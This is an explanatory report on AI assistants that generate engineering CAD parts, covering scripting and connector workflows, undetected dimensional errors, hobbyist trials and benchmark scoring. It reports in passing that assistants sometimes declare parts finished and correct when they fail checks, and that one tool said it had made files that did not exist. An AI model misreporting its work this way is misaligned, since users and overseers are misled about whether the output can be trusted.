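# AI assistants in engineering design software: use by non-experts and undetected errors in generated parts

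## From a plain-language request to a physical part

An AI design assistant is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that creates or changes designs by writing code for engineering software or sending it commands. The user types a description of a part and gets a file that a 3D printer or machine shop can use. A typical request, adapted from one in *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* by de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026), asks for a plate 150 mm long, 100 mm wide and 4 mm thick, with six equally spaced M5 holes on a centred circle 60 mm in diameter. M5 is a standard metric screw size with a 5 mm thread diameter.

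Typing the request requires none of the training needed to draw that plate in professional software, so the assistants open the work to non-experts. Non-experts here are people who lack the training to judge whether a design meets its engineering requirements, however skilled they are at other things.

### How software stores a shape

Engineers define the shape of a part in computer-aided design (CAD) software. They draw a flat outline, give it dimensions, pull it into a solid, then cut holes and round edges. The program keeps the dimensions and operations as an editable list, so changing a thickness from 4 mm to 6 mm rebuilds whatever depends on it. A design stored this way is called a parametric model. *CAD by Conversation* (Mortier, 2026), an introduction for hobbyists by the head of a company that makes a script-based design tool, compares a parametric model to a recipe.

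The geometry kernel, the component beneath the menus, carries out each operation and computes the exact solid. It stores the solid as a boundary representation, or B-rep, which consists of faces, edges and corners and the mathematics of each. The wall of a drilled hole, for example, is a cylinder with a radius and an axis, and the kernel can return both. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation* that the list of operations and the B-rep depend on each other. An instruction to round an edge has to identify a particular edge, which exists only because earlier operations produced it. If the instruction picks the wrong edge, the kernel can still build a valid solid with the rounding in the wrong place.

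A triangle mesh approximates the surface with small flat triangles instead of describing it mathematically, so a round hole becomes a many-sided one. The software of de Curtò and colleagues, for instance, gives every hole 96 straight sides. On a 5.5 mm hole, those sides stray from the true circle by less than two thousandths of a millimetre, which hardly matters for fit. The bigger problem is that the mesh doesn't store the hole's dimensions. The B-rep has a cylinder of radius 2.75 mm, but the mesh has only a couple of hundred triangles, so a user who wants a 6 mm hole has no number to change.

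The STEP file format is an international standard for transferring product data between the systems that design and manufacturing firms use, according to the Library of Congress' *STEP-file, ISO 10303-21*. It can carry the exact solid. The company 3D Systems developed another format, STL, in the late 1980s for early 3D printers. An STL file contains only triangles, each stored as three corners and a direction that marks the outside. The Library of Congress' *STL (STereoLithography) File Format Family* notes that people still often call it the de facto standard for 3D printing. STL has no field for the material or for a tolerance, the permitted deviation from a stated dimension. It also has no units, according to Kaitai Struct's format description, so a plate 150 units long can come out 150 millimetres or 150 inches long, depending on a setting in the program that reads the file.

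### Three routes from words to shape

In many research systems, the language model writes a CAD script, a short program that lists the operations a designer would otherwise perform by clicking. In *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026), for example, a planning model turns the request into a structured list of components, outer dimensions, hole counts and hole diameters. A coding model then writes a script for CadQuery, an open Python library of CAD operations. The script runs in an isolated process with a 60-second limit, and the Open CASCADE kernel builds the solid. If the script crashes, the error text goes back to a model that rewrites the code, up to three times. If it runs, the software exports STEP and STL files and reads the solid's volume, outer dimensions and other properties from the kernel.

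Mortier describes a shorter workflow for hobbyists, in which the user asks a chatbot for code, pastes it into a browser-based editor, exports an STL file and opens that file in the printing software, with no step for measuring the part.

De Curtò and colleagues use a more constrained variant, in which the model fills in a form and ordinary software builds the geometry from it. For a plate, the form has entries for width, height and thickness, and for the coordinates and diameter of each hole. It has no entry for a hole's depth, so every hole goes all the way through the plate. This prevents errors in hole depth, but it also excludes designs that need a hole to stop partway.

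An assistant can also operate a running CAD program through software called a connector. Most connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a specification for linking language models to other programs. The connector publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies its inputs. The model chooses a tool, fills in the values and sends the call. The connector carries out the call and returns a result, and the model then decides on the next call. *TOOLCAD* (2026) builds such a link to FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, with tools for drawing sketches and combining solids. *DeciCAD* (2026) is closer to a product and lets users create, modify, inspect, assemble and export FreeCAD documents by conversation. Commercial programs also have connectors, including the one on Anthropic's *Autodesk Fusion* (2026) page.

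The protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also has connectors report errors to the model, such as a value outside the permitted range, so that the model can correct itself and retry. Neither safeguard is much help against a wrong but plausible number. A circle radius of 31 mm where the user needed 30 mm falls inside any sensible range, and a non-expert who sees the call has little reason to refuse it.

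Other generators skip CAD operations and turn text or a picture directly into a mesh. *InstructMesh* (Faruqi, Hradilak and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which one part of the model produces a coarse structure and another refines it into a detailed surface. In Trellis, the generator InstructMesh builds on, the coarse structure is a grid with 64 cells along each side. If the grid spanned a 150 mm plate, each cell would cover about 2.3 mm, and the refining stage would fill in everything finer. Developers typically train these models on images, which rewards a convincing appearance over accurate geometry. In one of the paper's examples, the generator sealed a mug with a lid. Such flaws, according to the paper, may become apparent only when someone makes the object and uses it. This may not matter for a figurine, but the method is poorly suited to the plate because nothing in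 it ties a number in the request to a dimension of the surface.

### From the file to the part

Up to four stages lie between the file and a part in use, and most of them include no check that the shape is what was intended.

Simulation comes first, if it happens at all. Finite element analysis (FEA) divides the part as drawn into small elements and computes stress, deformation or heat in each. The user supplies the material, the loads and the places where the part is held. The software takes the loads as given, so it produces a stress plot whether or not they are correct.

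Next, other software translates the shape into instructions for a machine. Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software computes the tool's path for cutting metal, and a slicer computes the layers for printing. *The StL Format*, a technical description of the file type, explains that a slicing algorithm uses the triangles to determine the cross-sections to build. Gaps in the surface can disrupt this calculation. A hole 1 mm from its proper place only moves an outline within each layer, so it cannot disrupt the slicing.

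The printer or milling machine then follows its instructions and adds small deviations of its own, which is why engineering drawings carry tolerances.

Inspection is the one stage that could check the part against an independent standard. In a first-article inspection, someone measures the first finished piece against the specification, the stated requirements for the part. In *Done Is Not Correct*, a study of how often assistants deliver wrong parts as finished, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) expect machine shops to catch some of the errors. Where a shop works from a separate drawing, they expect first-article inspection to reject a misplaced circle of holes, and assembly to expose a hole that is too shallow. But in some workflows the 3D model is itself the specification, so the inspector compares the part with the same wrong geometry and passes it. Their reasoning, based on how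 shops work, seems sound, but they did not test it in a shop.

A hobbyist usually has no drawing and no inspector. Without these, release to manufacture (the decision that a file may be printed, machined or ordered) takes only a click, and the part is first checked when the hobbyist tries to bolt it on.

### Silent errors and four questions

Some failures are obvious because the script crashes or the kernel cannot build the shape. These loud failures mostly waste time, because the user or the assistant knows to try again. A silent error is a fault in a generated design that produces no error message and leaves a file that opens and looks plausible. Rodrigues and colleagues use the related term "silent failure" more narrowly, for a valid solid that fails at least one check after the assistant has made a completion claim, a statement that the part is finished and correct.

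Developers can prevent many obvious failures without reducing the number of undetected ones. *GOPR-CAD* (2026) restricts the model to operations with compatible inputs and outputs, which eliminates steps that could not run, but the paper notes that this does not guarantee that the design matches the request.

Four separate questions hide in the everyday one of whether a file is "right".

Any viewer can show whether a part file opens, but that reveals little about whether the part is correct. In a task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of tests for assistants that operate a computer through its screen, an agent had to rebuild a support bracket in FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. It wrote a script, viewed the result from an angle and revised the script twice. It then exported a STEP file, confirmed that the file existed on disk and checked the bracket once more from the front. The bracket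 received a partial score of 0.35.

The kernel checks whether the solid is valid. Open CASCADE's *BRepCheck_Analyzer Class Reference* lists the conditions: the outlines of faces must close and must not cross themselves, neighbouring faces must be consistent about which side is out, and the shell around a solid must have no gaps. The function receives only the shape, so it cannot check whether the size or position matches what anyone asked for.

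To check whether the part matches the specification, someone or something has to measure it and compare the results with each requirement in the request.

Measuring the file cannot show whether the specification meets the need, because that depends on what the part is for, what it touches and what it has to carry.

### A circle of holes 2 mm too wide

Suppose the plate from the opening request is a cover that bolts onto a housing with six threaded holes. The centres of those holes lie on a circle 60 mm in diameter, called the pitch circle. Each bolt must pass freely through the cover. For M5 bolts, Industrial Press' *Machinery's Handbook, 31st Edition* (2020), a standard workshop reference, gives a preferred hole diameter of 5.5 mm, with 5.3 mm where alignment is critical and 5.8 mm where the parts need room for adjustment. A 5 mm bolt centred in a 5.5 mm hole has 0.25 mm of play on every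 side.

If the script sets the radius to 31 mm instead of 30 mm, the pitch circle grows to 62 mm and each hole in the cover sits 1 mm further out than the thread beneath it. Each bolt has only 0.25 mm of play, so none can enter while the cover is centred. Sliding the cover sideways by 1 mm lines up one hole but leaves the opposite one 2 mm out. No two bolts can go in together, because even neighbouring holes are 31 mm apart in the cover and 30 mm apart in the housing, and the combined play of two bolts is only 0.5 mm. The holes would have to be 7 mm across for all six bolts to fit.

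The two covers look the same on screen. De Curtò and colleagues send images 384 pixels wide to a vision model that critiques each part. A 150 mm plate filling the width of such an image would appear at about two and a half pixels per millimetre. Barkley and colleagues say that image-based scores generally cannot resolve errors of about a millimetre, so they add kernel measurements.

Exact measurements reveal an error only if they include a quantity that the error changes. Moving all six holes outward by the same amount doesn't change the cover's outer dimensions, volume, centre of mass, or number of faces, edges and corners. Apart from validity, *CADSmith* reads only these quantities from the kernel, though its checking model also reads the script, where it could spot the 31. Measuring the distance between the centres of two opposite holes, which is 62 mm, would reveal the error.

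A hole that stops halfway through the cover is hard to spot for a different reason. From above, its rim is the same circle in the same place. The cover's volume is only about 48 cubic millimetres greater than if the hole went all the way through, less than a tenth of one percent of 59,400, and it has thirteen faces instead of twelve because the hole has a floor. Assistants do make such parts. Rodrigues and colleagues report a plate 8 mm thick whose four holes were only 5 mm deep. Their grading software detected the error only after they added a check on the depth of each hole. Another part, a bushing 30 mm long, had a bore that ended at 15 mm.

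The table lists the answers to the four questions for each of four versions of the cover. In the last version, the assistant did exactly what the user asked, but the number the user gave was wrong.

| | 60 mm circle, as requested | 62 mm circle drawn by mistake | One hole 2 mm deep | 60 mm circle, as requested, but the housing's threads lie on 62 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File opens | yes | yes | yes | yes |
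| Solid is valid | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Part matches specification | yes | no | no | yes |
| Specification meets need | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bolts that fit at once | six | none with the cover centred, one if it slides | five | none with the cover centred, one if it slides |

### What an expert adds

A non-expert who is told to measure the distance between two holes can do it in a few clicks, but an engineer knows why that distance matters. The cover would probably still do its job if its outline were a millimetre off, whereas the pitch circle and the diameter and depth of the holes determine whether it can be fitted at all. Knowing what the part must do, and which dimensions and relations matter for it, is called design intent. A parametric model can record some of it, for example as a single pitch-circle dimension on which all six holes depend. The form that de Curtò and colleagues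 use has no entry for a pitch circle. It contains the 60 mm only implicitly, in six pairs of coordinates, so anyone who wants to check that dimension has to know to calculate it from them.

An engineer also notices what a request leaves out. "Six M5 holes" does not specify whether the bolts pass through the plate or screw into it. De Curtò and colleagues' standing instructions to the model make every M5 hole a 5.5 mm clearance hole. That suits the cover, but in a plate that has to hold the threads itself, a 5 mm bolt would slide through. For later rounds, they also instruct the model to add rounding if the design has none. Both defaults are reasonable, but each is a design decision that someone else made and that the user may never hear about.

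Sometimes a request can describe two different parts. One request in the tests by Rodrigues and colleagues was for an L-shaped bracket with a 60 × 40 mm base and an 8 mm wall. The bracket is 40 mm deep if the wall stands inside the base and 48 mm deep if it stands outside. The grading software treated 40 mm as correct, on the grounds that engineers normally give the legs of such brackets as overall lengths. A co-author who is a practising mechanical engineer, and who had written neither the requests nor the grader, assumed 48 mm. So training does not remove the ambiguity, though an engineer could have resolved it by asking the customer one question.

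Most systems that write CadQuery code from text generate it in one go, according to *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026), and even those that revise their code treat the user's words as a fixed specification. The paper's own system checks the description and fills in what is missing before writing any code. This can reveal a missing depth or an ambiguous base, but if the user says the threads in a housing lie on a 60 mm circle, someone still has to measure the housing to confirm it.

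## Tools in use and what makers and reviewers report

On 28 April 2026 Autodesk, a large maker of engineering software, released a connector between its CAD program Fusion and Anthropic's Claude. In the launch announcement, *Bringing Fusion onto Claude for Creative Work* (2026), the company promised subscribers a faster route from an idea to something they could manufacture. Fusion's users range from machine shops to people with a 3D printer at home, so the connector reaches both professionals and non-experts.

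### What the Fusion connector can do

Claude works in Fusion through four tools. Another company, Adom, makes software that relays these tools, and its documentation, *Fusion*, describes each one. The read tool searches for files, looks things up in Fusion's programming manual and takes screenshots from named directions. The execute tool runs Python scripts in the open design and can open, save and close documents. The update tool undoes and redoes steps, and the fourth tool reads circuit boards but can't change them.

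None of the connector's tools is dedicated to a single operation such as drilling a hole. Instead, Claude writes a script for each change and Fusion runs it. A connector with a separate drilling tool could at least reject a diameter outside a set range, but the execute tool accepts any script and returns an error only if the script fails.

Users have some control. The connector stays off until someone ticks a box in Fusion's preferences, and Claude Desktop, the Anthropic program it works with, has a screen for adjusting tool permissions. Claude is supposed to save a document only when the user explicitly asks. Idriss (2026) assures Autodesk's customers in *Fusion Comes to Claude for Creative Work* that the AI makes no changes on its own. This is true in that Claude waits for a request, but one request can lead to a script that changes dozens of features.

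None of the four tools previews the new shape before a change takes effect. If the permission settings require it, Claude first asks the user to approve the Python code. Otherwise, the user first sees the change in the finished geometry. Anthropic lists the immediate display of results as a key feature of the connector.

Users who limit Claude to reading for safety also take away its main way of measuring a part. According to Adom's description, the read tool returns pictures, file names and the values in any open dialog box, but not the distance between two holes. To measure that distance, Claude has to run a script with the execute tool, which is also the tool that changes geometry.

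### "High-precision geometry" and everyday use

On its product page, *Connect Claude to Fusion to start designing with AI*, Autodesk offers to turn prompts into "high-precision geometry" for makers as well as product designers and mechanical engineers. In *Introducing the Fusion MCP*, a post on Autodesk's blog from early May, Krenisky (2026) extended the offer to people who have never used CAD, saying they would be able to describe an idea, get a digital starting point and refine it into something manufacturable.

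A more cautious assessment had appeared by 29 June. In *How to Improve Your Fusion Workflow with the Claude Desktop Connector*, Krenisky (2026) wrote that building geometry from text prompts was impressive to watch but "isn't dependable enough yet for everyday use". He recommended using the connector for reports, screenshots, renaming and exports instead.

Both statements can be true, because Fusion draws a wrong dimension as precisely as a right one. A beginner who reads "high-precision" has no particular reason to distinguish precision from correctness.

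The June advice is less clear about the simple parts a non-expert is likely to want. Autodesk lists brackets, mounting plates, gears and plain enclosures among the things Claude can script, and says well-defined geometry works best. It advises against using the connector for complex production models or large assemblies with high precision requirements, or as a replacement for engineering judgment. But a bracket that is simple to draw may still have a demanding use, such as holding up a heavy shelf.

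Autodesk also tells users to begin a project with screenshots and data queries, and to save before Claude runs any script that modifies the design. The connector supports undo. These precautions protect existing work from a bad change only if the user notices it.

Two competitors have described how Claude performs in Fusion. Adam's *Autodesk Fusion MCP, explained* (2026) reports that hands-on tests went well for a pyramid with explicit dimensions and for rounding about two dozen edges to a stated radius. Loosely specified shapes, such as a badge, came out wrong more often than not. Adam, which sells its own CAD assistant, gives no counts. Leo AI's *AI for CAD Tools*, which describes a community-built Fusion connector, also rates simple enclosures and brackets as reliable. Competitors have little reason to overstate Claude's abilities, so their agreement on simple shapes is stronger evidence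 than their criticism of its other results.

The best-known success comes from David Soria Parra, who has an interest in Claude doing well because he works at Anthropic, which makes it. He asked Claude for a printable rack with three trays for the circuit boards of Framework laptops. PC Gamer reported in July 2026 that Claude looked up the dimensions, designed the rack in Fusion and produced print files and a shopping list. The boards fitted after two or three iterations, with room for the heat pipe, but how hot they would run in the rack was still unknown.

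### Other ways to build the tool

Onshape, a browser-based CAD program for professionals, has a scripting language called FeatureScript. Users can write custom features in it that work like built-in commands. *Is Text-to-Code a Precursor to Text-to-CAD?* (Wong, 2026) shows a garden hose thread that someone made by prompting a chatbot for the code. A feature like this can be worth checking carefully because an engineer can examine it once and use it in many parts, but any error the engineer misses will recur in all of them.

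Onshape's AI Advisor is a much more modest tool that answers questions from Onshape's documentation. In *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot*, Grabowski, a CAD journalist with an engineering degree, opened a demonstration assembly, selected a part and asked how thick it should be. The assistant recommended the program's Thickness Analysis tool and linked to a general video about new features, which would not have helped a non-expert choose a thickness. Grabowski found the answer too wordy.

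Zoo generates parts from text in its own scripting language and exports them as exact solids in STEP files. Mortier places it closer to mechanical engineering than the mesh-based tools are. Users can adjust dimensions with sliders or type further requests, according to *We Tested 7 Text-to-CAD Tools* (2025) by Xometry, a company that sells manufacturing services.

Nurb is a tool for people who want something 3D printed. On PyPI's *nurb* page, its developers promise a slider for every dimension, a live view that the user can cut open, and a check for printing problems. Such a check is useful for a beginner, but it covers whether a printer can make the shape, not whether the part will fit.

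Sliders show dimensions to people who would never open a measuring tool. But the numbers come from the design's script and do not always match the sizes of the finished solid. If a script uses a diameter where it needs a radius, the slider can show 60 mm while the circle is 120 mm across.

Some tools prompt the user for details before they start, but not always about the part's purpose. Vondy, one of the tools in Xometry's comparison, prompts for the type of model and the file format, neither of which would show what the part has to fit.

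### Three prompts and a lock washer

In August 2025, Xometry's reviewers gave each tool the same three engineering prompts, using only free versions. The easiest prompt was for a cylinder 20 mm long, with an outer diameter of 5 mm and an inner diameter of 3 mm. Another was for a gear with 24 teeth, a 10 mm bore, six 5 mm mounting holes and several other specified dimensions. The hardest was for a manifold, a 150 × 100 × 50 mm block with three inlets and two outlets connected by internal channels. The table covers the five tools that attempt to produce CAD output.

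| Tool | Cylinder | Gear | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | accurate | inaccurate | no model |
| AdamCAD | accurate | accurate | simplified version |
| CADScribe | usable | did not match the request | no model |
| CADGPT | drawing code, no preview | geometric steps in text, no preview | geometric steps in text, no preview |
| Vondy | said it had made files, no working download | code to copy by hand | said it had made files, text only |

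Xometry gives these verdicts without publishing measurements. It says CADGPT interpreted the dimensions correctly, but CADGPT produced no shape during the test, so that verdict must be based on its text. The gear prompt also gives no positions for the six mounting holes. Any position would have met the request, so the holes in a gear judged "accurate" might still not line up with the part it bolts onto.

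In *Does Text-to-CAD Model Generation Really Work?*, written for the 3D-printing magazine All3DP, Magarotto and White (2025) describe a CADScribe error that is harder to notice than Vondy's missing files. They asked for a gear 5 mm thick and 30 mm in diameter, with 20 teeth and a 5 mm centre hole. When they opened the result in Fusion, the thickness, hole and diameter measured exactly as requested, but the teeth were not attached to the gear. The 30 mm was the diameter of the gear's body, though the prompt could also have meant the distance across the tips of the teeth.

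A shorter prompt, "Generate a simple gear with 20 teeth", gave the reviewers a connected solid but left every dimension to the software. They got a better result with a brush holder with four compartments, each 12 × 12 mm. The compartments measured correctly and the holder printed without trouble. CADScribe could not add a small tray, so the reviewers drew it themselves in Fusion, which a user without CAD skills could not have done.

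Grabowski's main test was a lock washer, a split ring that helps keep a nut from loosening. He has found that AI systems often get this part wrong. AdamCAD lets the user choose the underlying language model, and he tried four. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a correct washer in about 40 seconds. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 were quicker but inaccurate, and he gave up on Kimi K2.6 after an hour. One washer per model is too few to rank them, but the same request in the same product evidently produced both right and wrong parts. Grabowski could recognize the wrong ones because he knows what a lock washer looks like.

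### When people made the parts

In *Artificial Intelligence doing CAD*, tsp (2026), an engineer, describes connecting OpenAI's coding assistant Codex to FreeCAD and having it design a planetary gearbox, in which small gears circle a central one. The session took about an hour, with some steering. The gearbox needed no manual repairs to its geometry before printing and ran without play on the first try. In another session, ChatGPT produced a six-way vacuum fitting in a little over nine minutes, including the sharp sealing edges that the standard requires.

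These results depended a good deal on written rules that tsp gave the assistant. It had to confirm that holes went all the way through their targets, examine moving parts over their full range of motion, and check that a tool could reach each screw and that the parts could be assembled in order. Without such rules, tsp says, the setup only "sometimes kind of works".

The typical error was a mix-up between coordinate systems, so a calculation could be internally consistent and still put a feature in the wrong place. Rendered images helped because the assistant could see a hole that ended too early or two parts that overlapped, and then trace the faulty assumption. Such faults are easier to see in an image than a slightly oversized pitch circle, and tsp's assistant also had access to exact geometry.

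Non-experts had more difficulty. *Can Even Someone Who Has No CAD Skills Whatsoever Create Shapes Freely* (watabo, 2026) describes replacing a broken bag hook on a shelf. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, wrote the design in OpenSCAD, a program that builds shapes from scripts, and inspected its own rendered images. All watabo had to do was measure with a caliper, print the results and report how they fitted.

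They began sensibly with a test plate that had holes from 4.6 to 5.2 mm. A 4.8 mm rod did not fit into the 4.9 mm hole and could only just be pressed into the 5.0 mm one, so the design needed extra clearance. The first hook, made from several photographs and some measurements, looked nothing like the original. Corrections didn't help, and watabo scrapped the session.

The second attempt went better, partly because Claude asked what would hang from the hook, where it would mount and what one measurement referred to. In the preview, watabo noticed that the arm was too thick and that the part would not print well in the planned position. Claude turned the part on its side. The print took about half an hour and came out cleanly, but the screw did not fit into the hole.

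According to watabo, the likely cause was that turning the part had made the screw hole horizontal, and the top of a horizontal hole tends to sag during printing. The test plate had included only vertical holes. The project's standing instructions to Claude already warned about sagging and suggested a teardrop-shaped hole where precision mattered. A reprint didn't fit either, and watabo finally drilled the hole out.

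Other makers report a similar pattern. For a phone case, Babic measured the phone and had Claude write the OpenSCAD code. The preview showed a camera opening on the wrong side and holes that stuck out of the wall instead of going through it, but Babic had not yet printed the case and tried it on the phone. PrintPal, a company with a 3D-printing design tool, needed four prompts for a part that clips onto a standard equipment rail, and its *Designing a Custom DIN Rail Mount with an AI CAD Agent* reports that the first print did not fit. In The Rundown AI's *Prototype a custom 3D-printed ring holder with Claude Code*, a user with no engineering knowledge got a working threaded container on the eighth prototype.

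*Claude* (Stabley, January 2025) describes making brass plates to cover the gaps around new ceiling lights. Stabley, who had never used 3D modelling software, drew the plates in FreeCAD with instructions from the AI assistant Claude. A cutting service delivered them at half the needed size. Before reordering, Stabley asked Claude how to verify the measurements and checked the 120 mm outer diameter and 79 mm opening. The new plates fitted.

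Claude may not have caused that error. Stabley drew the part and suspects that a radius was halved one time too many, but the saved conversation was lost. The case still shows that a non-expert can catch a wrong size with little knowledge, as long as they know the right size and think to check it before ordering.

In all of these accounts, people tended to notice gross errors of shape on screen and errors of fit when they tried the part. Neither check tests strength. watabo reported that the repaired hook's strength "seems fine for now". tsp also printed a lawnmower cutting disk that ChatGPT had designed, and a disk like that can fit perfectly and still break at speed.

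### What non-experts gain, and how many there are

The same accounts also contain good reasons to use these tools. Mortier points to spacers, replacement caps and brackets that nobody sells or shares online. The bag hook was a repair of that sort. Babic found free case designs only for similar phone models, and Stabley's lights had come from Belgium and would have been hard to return. None of these jobs would have justified hiring an engineer.

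A bad print also wastes only some plastic and perhaps half an hour, and the user can describe the problem and try again. Making eight prototypes is a good way to design a ring holder.

Non-experts may also find it easier to move beyond decorative objects. Schwaar (2026), in *Claude Comes to CAD*, thinks the connector is beginning to narrow the gap between Fusion, which is daunting for beginners, and mesh generators, which are easy to use but unreliable. For professionals, the clearest gain is in routine work. Krenisky estimates that preparing pictures and data for a design review takes an hour by hand and a few minutes with Claude. This is a vendor's estimate for a sample model, but errors in review materials are easier to correct than errors in a finished part.

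It is unknown how many people without CAD training use these assistants. Autodesk's launch posts and product page give no user numbers. Adam counted roughly a dozen community-built Fusion connectors before the official one, the largest with just over a hundred stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are bookmarks, so they are a poor measure of use and don't show who the users are. The official connector requires a Fusion subscription, which Autodesk lists at $57 a month on annual billing. This probably keeps some hobbyists away.

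The trials can't establish an error rate either, because there are only a handful and the people who ran them chose their own prompts. Fabbaloo's *Natural Language Mechanical Design* reports that a user of one community-built connector made a vase, which can be several millimetres off and still be usable. People are also more likely to write up a finished part than an abandoned one, and several of the writers sell such tools or compete with them. To estimate how often assistants get parts wrong, someone would have to fix a large set of requests in advance and measure every result the same way.

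## Benchmark tests of generated parts

Researchers test generated parts with benchmarks, which usually include a correct reference part for each task and a program that scores the results. How many errors a benchmark reveals depends on what the program measures.

### Overlap and surface distance

The easiest test to pass is whether the code produces a shape. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a set of 600 parts with written descriptions, counts an output as invalid if the code crashes, runs for more than 60 seconds or leaves an empty or degenerate shape.

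These are mostly loud failures. To find silent errors, the scoring program has to compare the shape with something, and the usual choice is the reference part. Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume the two solids share, divided by the volume they fill together:

IoU = volume(G ∩ R) / volume(G ∪ R)

G is the generated solid and R is the reference solid. An IoU of 1 means they coincide, and 0 means they don't overlap.

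The other common score, the Chamfer distance, compares surfaces. The program scatters points over both surfaces and averages the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface:

CD = (1/|P|) Σ d(p, Q) + (1/|Q|) Σ d(q, P)

P is the set of points on the generated surface, and Q is the set of points on the reference surface. |P| and |Q| are the numbers of points in each set, and d(p, Q) is the distance from point p to the nearest point in Q. The first sum covers all points in P, and the second covers all points in Q. Lower values are better.

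Both scores average over the whole part, so a small feature hardly affects them. In the 150 × 100 × 4 mm plate from the opening request, the six 5.5 mm holes remove about 95 mm³ each, leaving 59,430 mm³ of material. If the model omits one hole, the volume rises by 0.16%. The correct plate lies entirely inside the faulty one, so the IoU is 59,430 / 59,525, or 0.998, even though the faulty plate is useless as a six-bolt cover. The cover with the 62 mm pitch circle still has an IoU of 0.996.

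The Chamfer distance is no better at detecting a missing hole. If the program scatters 30,000 points over each plate, as Wang and colleagues do, only about 65 of the points on the correct plate land on the wall of the hole that the generated plate lacks. Two scatterings over identical plates already give a distance of about 1 mm because the points don't coincide, and the missing hole adds a few thousandths of a millimetre.

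Wang and colleagues also scale every part to the same size before measuring this distance, so a part at half the requested size, like the brass plates Stabley first received, matches the reference perfectly.

Averages can also mislead because they leave out outputs that don't run, which have no shape to compare. Wang and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 write low-level drawing commands instead of CadQuery code for their simplest parts. The share of invalid outputs rose from 13.3% to 67.3%, yet the average IoU improved from 0.54 to 0.71, probably because only the easiest parts produced a shape. By contrast, Text2CAD, a model trained for CAD, failed to produce a shape for only 2 to 11% of requests, but its average IoU was between 0.03 and 0.08.

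### Measuring what the request states

A scoring program can also measure a part's holes. *CAD-bench* (2026), a set of 17 tasks, includes a test of its own scoring on deliberately faulty parts. One is a flange, a disc with a ring of bolt holes, that is missing all four holes. It scores 1.000 when the program checks only whether the part builds, 0.341 on a general comparison of geometry, and 0.176 on the full set of checks.

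Even the full checks give high scores to parts with smaller errors. A flange whose bolt circle is 1 mm too small scores 0.800. If the 1 mm refers to the diameter, every hole is half a millimetre out of position, twice the play the bolts have in the cover. A set of parts could therefore average 80% even if every part had a small error that made it unusable.

*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) combines both approaches. It compares volume, surface area and similar quantities with a reference, and measures named dimensions in the FreeCAD model. A score of zero on either set of checks makes the total zero. An error like the 62 mm pitch circle changes neither volume nor surface area, so the main protection against it is the check on the pitch circle itself.

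By default, that check allows a deviation of 1%. A 60.6 mm circle would pass, although each hole would be 0.3 mm out of position, which is more than the play in the bolts allows. The benchmark's engineers can set a tighter limit for a particular dimension, but they have to know which dimensions need one.

Measuring a part also works better than looking at it when a model does the checking. In *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 17,900 CAD programs unrelated to CAD-bench, models answered numerical questions about parts, once from pictures and once from the code. Models including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did consistently worse from pictures, which is a weakness in any assistant that checks its work with screenshots.

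### Code that runs and parts that pass

Two papers share the name CADEngBench. In the smaller study, a workshop paper, Singh and Dubey, in *CADEngBench*, gave five models 40 mechanical parts to write in CadQuery. They score each part at four levels:

- L0: the code runs and produces a valid solid.
- L1: the shape matches the reference.
- L2: the part rebuilds correctly when its dimensions change, and the dimensions satisfy the stated constraints.
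- L3: the part satisfies formulas for its physical behaviour.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 22 of 40 parts passing overall. CADCoder, a model that specialises in CAD code, passed 39 of 40 at L0, which checks only whether the code runs, but 2 of 40 at L2 and 1 of 40 overall.

A part can be correct at the requested size and still fail L2 because it comes out wrong at another size, so the fall from 39 to 1 doesn't mean that 38 parts had the wrong shape. Such a failure matters to someone who adjusts the part with a slider, but may not to someone who prints it once.

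*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), the larger study, separates these problems better. It tested eight general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 300 parts, giving each model one attempt per part. Its L1 checks covered dimensions, numbers of features, the surfaces where the part meets others, and general manufacturing limits such as a minimum wall thickness of 1 mm.

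Of the 2,400 programs, 1,370 (57%) failed to produce a valid solid, 598 (25%) produced a valid solid that broke at least one requirement, and 432 (18%) produced one that passed all the L1 checks. An assistant that retries after a crash would remove many of the failures to produce a valid solid before the user saw them. Of the 1,030 valid solids, 58% were faulty.

Those 598 parts resemble the silent failures that Rodrigues and colleagues counted, but the models in this study had no chance to check their output, and nobody recorded whether they reported the parts as finished.

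In one example of an L2 fault from the study, a generated program tied the bolt circle to the radius of the flange. A user who makes the flange smaller also moves the bolt holes, perhaps without noticing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on tests for this kind of fault, passing 41.4% of the cases that Singh and colleagues could score.

All eight models were much better at changing an existing part than at making one from scratch. They made the requested change without damaging anything else in 59 to 72% of cases, but only 5 to 30% of their new parts passed L1. A non-expert who can find a proven design is probably better off asking for one change to it than asking for a new part.

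### Threads and gears that have to work

Four of the 17 tasks in *CAD-bench* test whether parts work together. One involves a bolt and nut with a custom thread, and the other three involve gearboxes. For the thread, the scoring program measures features such as its profile and pitch (the distance from one turn to the next). For the gearboxes, it runs a physics simulation in the graphics program Blender to check whether the parts transmit the required motion.

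The tests ran in April 2026. In 19 runs, a model wrote the code in a single attempt. In another 32, an agent, mostly GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 mini, could run its code and revise it. The agents handled ordinary parts well, averaging 0.906 on the flange, but averaged 0.512 on a small socket-head screw and 0.345 on a single gear.

On the functional tasks, the agents' designs could nearly always be built but worked poorly. The agents produced a buildable right-angle gearbox in 96.9% of attempts, but their average score was 4.0%. They produced a buildable bolt and nut in 93.8% of attempts, with an average score of 7.1%. A plausible bolt and nut without threads would have scored 40.6%, so the agents' versions must usually have had other faults.

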